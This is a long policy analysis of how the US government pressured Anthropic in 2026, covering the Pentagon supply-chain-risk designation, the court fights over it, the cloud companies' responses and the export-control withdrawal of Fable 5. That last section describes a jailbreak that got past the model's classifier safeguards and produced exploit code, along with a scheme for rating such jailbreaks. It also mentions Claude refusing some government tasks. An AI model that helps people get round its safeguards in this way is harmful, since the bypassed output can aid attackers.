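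That flexibility is also a drawback for the labs. A review letter does not stop subscribers from suing, and a later administration can change its mind. Review letters would also give officials new leverage, since they could hint that a favourable letter depended on something else the lab was doing.

The government already has considerable power over one safety decision, which is whether labs slow down together. It can refuse them an antitrust waiver and leave them to face the legal risk, and it doesn't need a cloud company to do this. This power works against caution, but it falls well short of a veto because each lab can still slow down alone.

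### Would weaker ties reduce the pressure?

The CMA's findings support the view that labs would be harder to pressure if they depended less on any one cloud company. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI fell as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers, and Anthropic's use of several suppliers was evidence against Google being able to influence it. By this reasoning, authorities that limit exclusive contracts or large investments would also make it harder for a government to pressure a lab through a cloud company.

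The main reply is that weaker ties would also reduce labs' access to capital. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its 2025 filing, and the Justice Department took the risk seriously enough to drop its demand. The argument is weaker for Anthropic now that it holds more than $200 billion and has publicly traded shares, but it still applies to younger labs.

Selling the shares would also leave in place the more important tie, the supply of computing. Google could still slow its deliveries to Anthropic and, without a stake in the company, would lose less by doing so. Limiting exclusive supply contracts would reduce the pressure more and still let cloud companies invest, though they might offer young labs less money if they could no longer count on the labs' business.

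## What did the cloud companies do when the Pentagon moved against Anthropic?

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the US military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, so his order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing and nearly half of its sales. The three companies kept supplying Anthropic and selling its models to civilian customers, but not for Pentagon work. Anthropic kept the two restrictions that had caused the dispute.

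### "All lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through other companies' platforms. A federal trial court in San Francisco reconstructed the history of the dispute from emails and sworn statements in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks a target without a person deciding.

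These two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them. After Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Cloud companies and Pentagon staff tested each version before anyone used it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible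 kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Officials also worried that a supplier might object during an operation. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to the bans.

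Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. The executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. But the comment had reached the Pentagon, most likely through the software company, so a business partner may have informed on Anthropic before any cloud company had to take a position.

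### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never give them a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, other agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

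The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Some senators called the position "incoherent", according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, an analysis by the law firm Venable from the following days.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity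 with Anthropic".

### A ban that covered every supplier at once

Renting chips to Anthropic and reselling Claude are clearly commercial activity, and buying more of Anthropic's shares probably is too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all hold places on the Pentagon's joint cloud contract, so Hegseth's words covered Anthropic's main suppliers and the most obvious replacement. They also covered SpaceX, which launches military satellites and began supplying Anthropic in May. Using several clouds therefore doesn't protect a lab from an order that applies to all of them.

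The ban could also have deprived the Pentagon of a cloud supplier that it could not quickly replace, because Amazon might well have chosen Anthropic if Hegseth had made it choose. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in early March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). If Amazon owned about 15% of it then (close to its projected stake after the November listing), its shares were worth about $57 billion. That is roughly 200 times the $277.5 million in annual defence revenue that Washington Technology's ranking credits to Amazon, though Amazon's true defence revenue is surely higher.

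Hegseth also had no legal authority for the ban. Venable compared it to a 2018 law, often called the Huawei ban, that stops federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecoms equipment even in their private business. Congress had passed nothing similar about Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wording.

However, Hegseth had not withdrawn the order by late August. When a judge asked the government in March to accept an injunction against the order, the government's lawyer refused and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". The federal court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without a statute, by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a bid this way would find it very hard to prove why.

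### Two narrower designations

The formal designations that followed were far narrower than Hegseth's post. He made two, under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
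| What the Pentagon can do | Keep the supplier out of national security systems | Bar the supplier from the Pentagon's contracts and subcontracts |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute sets no advance hearing | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The second requirement resembles the "least restrictive means" test in constitutional law but is a little easier to meet, because the secretary only has to rule out alternatives that are reasonably available.

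One less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with that. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Congress no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 3252 also required him to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered, but the Northern District of California found that his six identical letters to committees discussed none. The government's lawyers later argued that ending Anthropic's own contract would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products. That concern is reasonable, since the military mostly got Claude through partners. But the court noted that the Pentagon had not raised it when it made the designation, and that ordinary procurement rules can also exclude subcontractors.

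The formal notice did not affect most of Anthropic's business with the cloud companies. Amodei read it as barring only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" contractors' Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later confirmed much of this reading in court. According to *ICYMI*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the department said military contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. Under section 3252, they could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

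Amazon could therefore keep renting chips to Anthropic and selling Claude to banks, as long as it kept Claude out of what it supplied to the Pentagon.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received the notice, Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay available to all its customers except the Pentagon, and that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon made similar statements, as Gold reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label*. Google kept offering Claude through Vertex AI. Amazon kept it on Bedrock and on GovCloud, its cloud for government work, as The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reported.

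All three gave these assurances after the narrower notice arrived. In the days between Hegseth's post and the notice, when the ban seemed to cover everything, none announced that it was leaving Anthropic, but none is known to have publicly promised to stand by it either.

Amazon also said it would help military customers move to other models on its cloud. This made commercial sense because Amazon could keep customers who had to give up Claude.

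The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look for other models, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Lockheed gets most of its revenue from the US government and said it did not depend on any single AI supplier, so it had much to lose by resisting and little to gain. The cloud companies had the opposite incentives because they had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and got only a small share of their revenue from the Pentagon.

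Microsoft went further than Amazon and Google by supporting Anthropic in court. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief asking the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It complained mainly about its own costs, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given contractors no time, so they would have to start checking and rebuilding products immediately. Microsoft added that the government had never publicly used this power against an American company. The only comparable public order it could find was against a foreign software company, Acronis, in 2025.

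Microsoft also told the judge that it still feared a wider ban. The formal notice allowed it to keep doing commercial business with Anthropic, but Hegseth had said in an earlier public post that he would forbid this. Although the notice had replaced the post for practical purposes, Microsoft had to plan for the possibility that he would follow through.

Microsoft's view of the bans themselves was close to Anthropic's. It wrote that AI should not conduct mass surveillance at home or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". It said it believed the government agreed, and called for a negotiated settlement. It made arguments about cost, disruption and procedure, but did not argue that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

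GeekWire's *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance* interpreted the filing as a sign of closer ties between Microsoft and Anthropic and of Microsoft's willingness to oppose the government. But that willingness had limits, as the list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes none from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed one in a personal capacity. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. Trade associations let companies object to a policy without each doing so under its own name.

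Reuters reported in early March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm it. There is no public evidence that Jassy, or anyone at Google or Microsoft, asked Amodei to lift the two bans, or that officials asked a cloud company to make that request. Hegseth's post told companies to cut ties with Anthropic, not to press it to change its position.

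The cloud companies soon increased their business with Anthropic. By the end of May, Anthropic had announced large new agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and had signed its first contract with SpaceX. A court had suspended Hegseth's order by then, but companies that expected the Pentagon to punish them for working with Anthropic would still have been less likely to sign multiyear contracts.

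### The Pentagon's other suppliers

Anthropic started the dispute in an unusually strong position. Until shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and the military kept using it in its campaign against Iran after the designation, as Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic's competitors quickly weakened that position.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI claimed to have the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic, but later had to amend the agreement. Sam Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also told the Pentagon, publicly and privately, that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

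In late April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions. Google thus seems to have accepted for its own models the principle Anthropic had refused.

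On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified AI work with a larger group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Most of Anthropic's largest suppliers were now helping the Pentagon do without Claude. They were free to do this, and the agreements didn't reduce the computing they supplied to Anthropic. But the agreements took away much of the bargaining power Anthropic had as the only supplier on the classified network, and a government doesn't need cloud companies to pressure a lab if they will sell it a substitute for the lab's model.

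### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because of the two statutes. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon's written reasons were all in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government had since stopped defending that claim. The remaining reason was a lack of trust, which Michael had blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment.

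She also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he called the company a risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin ruled that the ban on contractors was unlawful and called it a "secondary boycott", meaning an attempt to hurt a company by making others stop dealing with it. This is the most direct ruling so far on a government using a lab's business partners to pressure the lab. The case was relatively easy because Hegseth had published the demand and the government could name no statute that allowed it. A private call to Amazon would have been much harder to challenge.

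On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

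On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had given that incident little weight because Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. Katsas also relied on the disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation. In his view, these events gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

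The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and ruled that this did not violate the First Amendment. If that reasoning stands, a lab will have little free-speech protection when a government customer excludes it for refusing to lift a usage ban. The lab would have a stronger claim if officials punished it for defending the ban in public, but the two motives are hard to separate when a lab both refuses to lift the ban and publicly defends it.

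A sensible argument for the D.C. Circuit's position is that a military may reasonably prefer not to build its systems around a model that might refuse an order, and that judges are poorly placed to say how large that risk is. But this better explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, which nobody disputed it could do, than why it needed a statute about sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and that Congress had different threats in mind. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

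On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. No decision has been reported since, so the section 4713 designation remains in force as of early December 2026. Lin's ruling blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on contractors. The cloud companies can therefore do business with Anthropic but cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work.

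### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic's annual revenue rate nevertheless grew from almost $20 billion in early March to about $68 billion in the third quarter. Lin warned against reading too much into figures from after March, because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The growth does suggest that Pentagon work, which was still banned, was a small part of Anthropic's business. That lawful restriction gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic, far less than the unlawful measure would have.

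Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation*). Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. If a bank avoids Claude because it fears trouble with the government, that puts commercial pressure on Anthropic even though no cloud company is involved.

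### Did the cloud companies shield Anthropic?

One reading is that the cloud companies shielded Anthropic from the Pentagon's pressure. They kept doing business with Anthropic after Hegseth told them to stop. If even one hyperscaler had obeyed the literal order for a few weeks, Anthropic would have lost a large part of its computing capacity while it waited for a judge to rule. Microsoft also criticised the Pentagon, an important customer, under its own name within days.

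The other reading is that the companies did exactly what the law required. They stopped selling Claude to the Pentagon when the designation took effect, without waiting to see whether a court would uphold it. They gave public assurances after their lawyers had a formal document to study, and those assurances closely matched its limits. Amazon helped customers switch away from Claude, and all three companies took on classified work that reduced the Pentagon's need for it.

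The second reading explains nearly everything that Amazon and Google are known to have done. The main exception is Microsoft's brief, which no law required, though it also protected Microsoft's own products and contracts. The companies shielded Anthropic mostly because the statutes were narrow and doing so served their own interests. If Congress had passed a ban like the one on Huawei equipment, they would very likely have obeyed it.

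The dispute only partly tests whether a government can sway a lab through its cloud companies. The Pentagon had some leverage over the cloud companies, and they had strong leverage over Anthropic but did not use it. It is unclear how they would have responded to a smaller, private request, such as to delay some chips until Anthropic became more flexible.

Anthropic has not lifted either ban. It made its main concession in ordinary contract talks with the Pentagon, before Hegseth had threatened anyone, when it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military use.

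## How did a warning from Amazon lead to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models?

On 11 June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that the company's researchers had got past a safeguard on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

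### Distrust before the release

Officials already doubted Anthropic's judgement. The company had introduced Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. Amazon and Microsoft were among the twelve launch partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others.

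One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when officials asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House told reporters that it had first threatened export controls over this dispute. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had acted without any such threat.

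The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. On 11 June, the day of Jassy's warning, it became public that the agency's director had reportedly said Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an exercise. The commentary *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that this quotation came from a series of misunderstandings and some people in government took it too literally.

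An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful AI models before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says the US government explicitly approved the release.

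### From Jassy's call to the shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass soon after finding it. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy then had a call with White House officials on Thursday 11 June about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

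*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Both versions come from people who know Amazon's side, and neither describes Amazon as setting out to report its partner. Both could be true if officials had earlier asked Amazon in general terms what it thought of the model. Amazon says only that it's "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details.

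At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Eastern time, Friday 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross discuss the model |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei |
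| About 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Afternoon | Amodei defends the safeguards in calls with Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

Most of these times come from Anthropic or people close to it. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, which is hard to reconcile with a first call at about one o'clock. The two sides also disagree about why Amodei took an hour to come to the phone. Officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, and Anthropic called this "absolutely false". By Anthropic's timings, the order arrived nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ended, so the company had longer than the deadline implied, though it may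 not have known that at the time.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Under the US rule on deemed exports, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A company that shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may need the same licence it would need to send the design to Canada.

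Lutnick applied this rule to the two models. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The order covered users in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

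Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality when a request came in. An internet address in Ohio does not show whether the user is a French student. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may never deal with the people using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that their own internal tools and automated agents could also breach the order if foreign staff used them. Anthropic could either block all users or risk prosecution.

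Lutnick apparently wanted this result. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back after reading the letter to say that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The administration thus used a rule about nationality to get the models withdrawn from the whole market, ten days after the president had ruled out mandatory licensing.

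Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that the order had not gone through interagency review.

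The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China. The order, however, also applied to Britons and Canadians. A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user receives answers but not the model's weights or source code, and the Bureau had said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count as a release of it.

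The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has complained about this. But finished programs carry a similar risk, because a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code, and the export rules still exclude them from deemed exports. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order and sent its engineers to Washington.

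### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the fault?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards, officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

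People close to Anthropic say the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. They deny that there was any begging or that the company refused to fix anything. The officials themselves say Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. Nobody on Anthropic's side claims that he offered to pull it, so both sides seem to agree that Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily that afternoon. They disagree about whether the finding was serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

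Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, which creates a wide safety margin that an attacker must get through to reach anything harmful. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which get the model to answer requests within this margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic regards Amazon's finding as minor, but also calls it "a borderline case".

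Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

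Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), a group of security researchers told officials in an open letter that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

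This evidence is limited, partly because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. The NSA reviewed the finding for the White House and concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, which is a much more serious claim than a minor bypass. A method that produced little in Amazon's tests might produce more when used by skilled people, and the NSA may have known that it did, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

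Officials also had a fair complaint that Amodei was inconsistent. He had compared the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled when he would not switch it off to deal with a known fault. Anthropic answers that no lab can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring withdrawal after every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

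### How much did Amazon's warning matter?

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", and he would not confirm that Jassy had called. Jassy's warning could still have prompted that evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. Those tests cannot have taken long, because Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

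The government might well have acted without Amazon, since it had already threatened export controls and the NSA wanted them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had also reportedly got past the safeguards. If so, officials would probably have heard about the problem that week anyway. But nobody has publicly identified the people at those companies who spoke to officials, and they may have been repeating Amazon's finding or answering calls from officials who had just heard it.

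Concern about Chinese access may also have played a part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the controls.

Unlike these earlier worries, Amazon's report explains why the government let Fable 5 launch on Tuesday and wanted it withdrawn by Friday. Officials had the NSA check the specific problem Amazon had reported, and most of the talks that followed were about fixing it. The report therefore probably determined when the government acted and the reason it gave. It is much less certain whether the government would have acted without it.

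The earlier disputes help explain why the response was so severe. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the Korean dispute and Amazon's warning had together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic with its most advanced technology, according to a copy of the article (*The Korean telecom giant at the center of Anthropic's Mythos controversy*, 2026). A senior official also said that Anthropic's response to the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic could have avoided the order, even after Amazon's warning, by pausing Fable 5 for a few days.

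Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected anything like export controls, though he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon stayed out of the negotiations that followed. An Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, led talks with the Commerce Department, the NSA and several White House offices. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected Anthropic's first set of changes, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

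The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after.

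Anthropic made one immediate change to its safeguards and several promises:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.
- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
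- Anthropic will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.
- A new team will monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and outside researchers can submit suspected ones through a new programme.

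Some of this built on nearly two years of work between Anthropic and the government. The classifier and the wider early access are the clearest changes to its safety decisions.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table below applies them to Amazon's finding, using what Anthropic has said about it.

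| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up even experts, compared with existing tools | Low, because weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, because Anthropic considers it narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear, though Anthropic called the bypass simple |
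| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to obtain | Unclear, for the same reason |

A simple bypass with modest effects could score low on the first two criteria and high on the others. Anthropic's proposal of 30 June did not explain how to combine the scores, so the two sides could have used it in June and still disagreed. Using it would at least have required them to identify which of the four criteria they disagreed about. The framework does not bind the government. The companies drafting it all have an interest in the result, since they sell AI models that officials might want withdrawn.

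### The preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman discussed the request with Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI released a preview to around 20 organisations, a number given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

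OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when to release their models.

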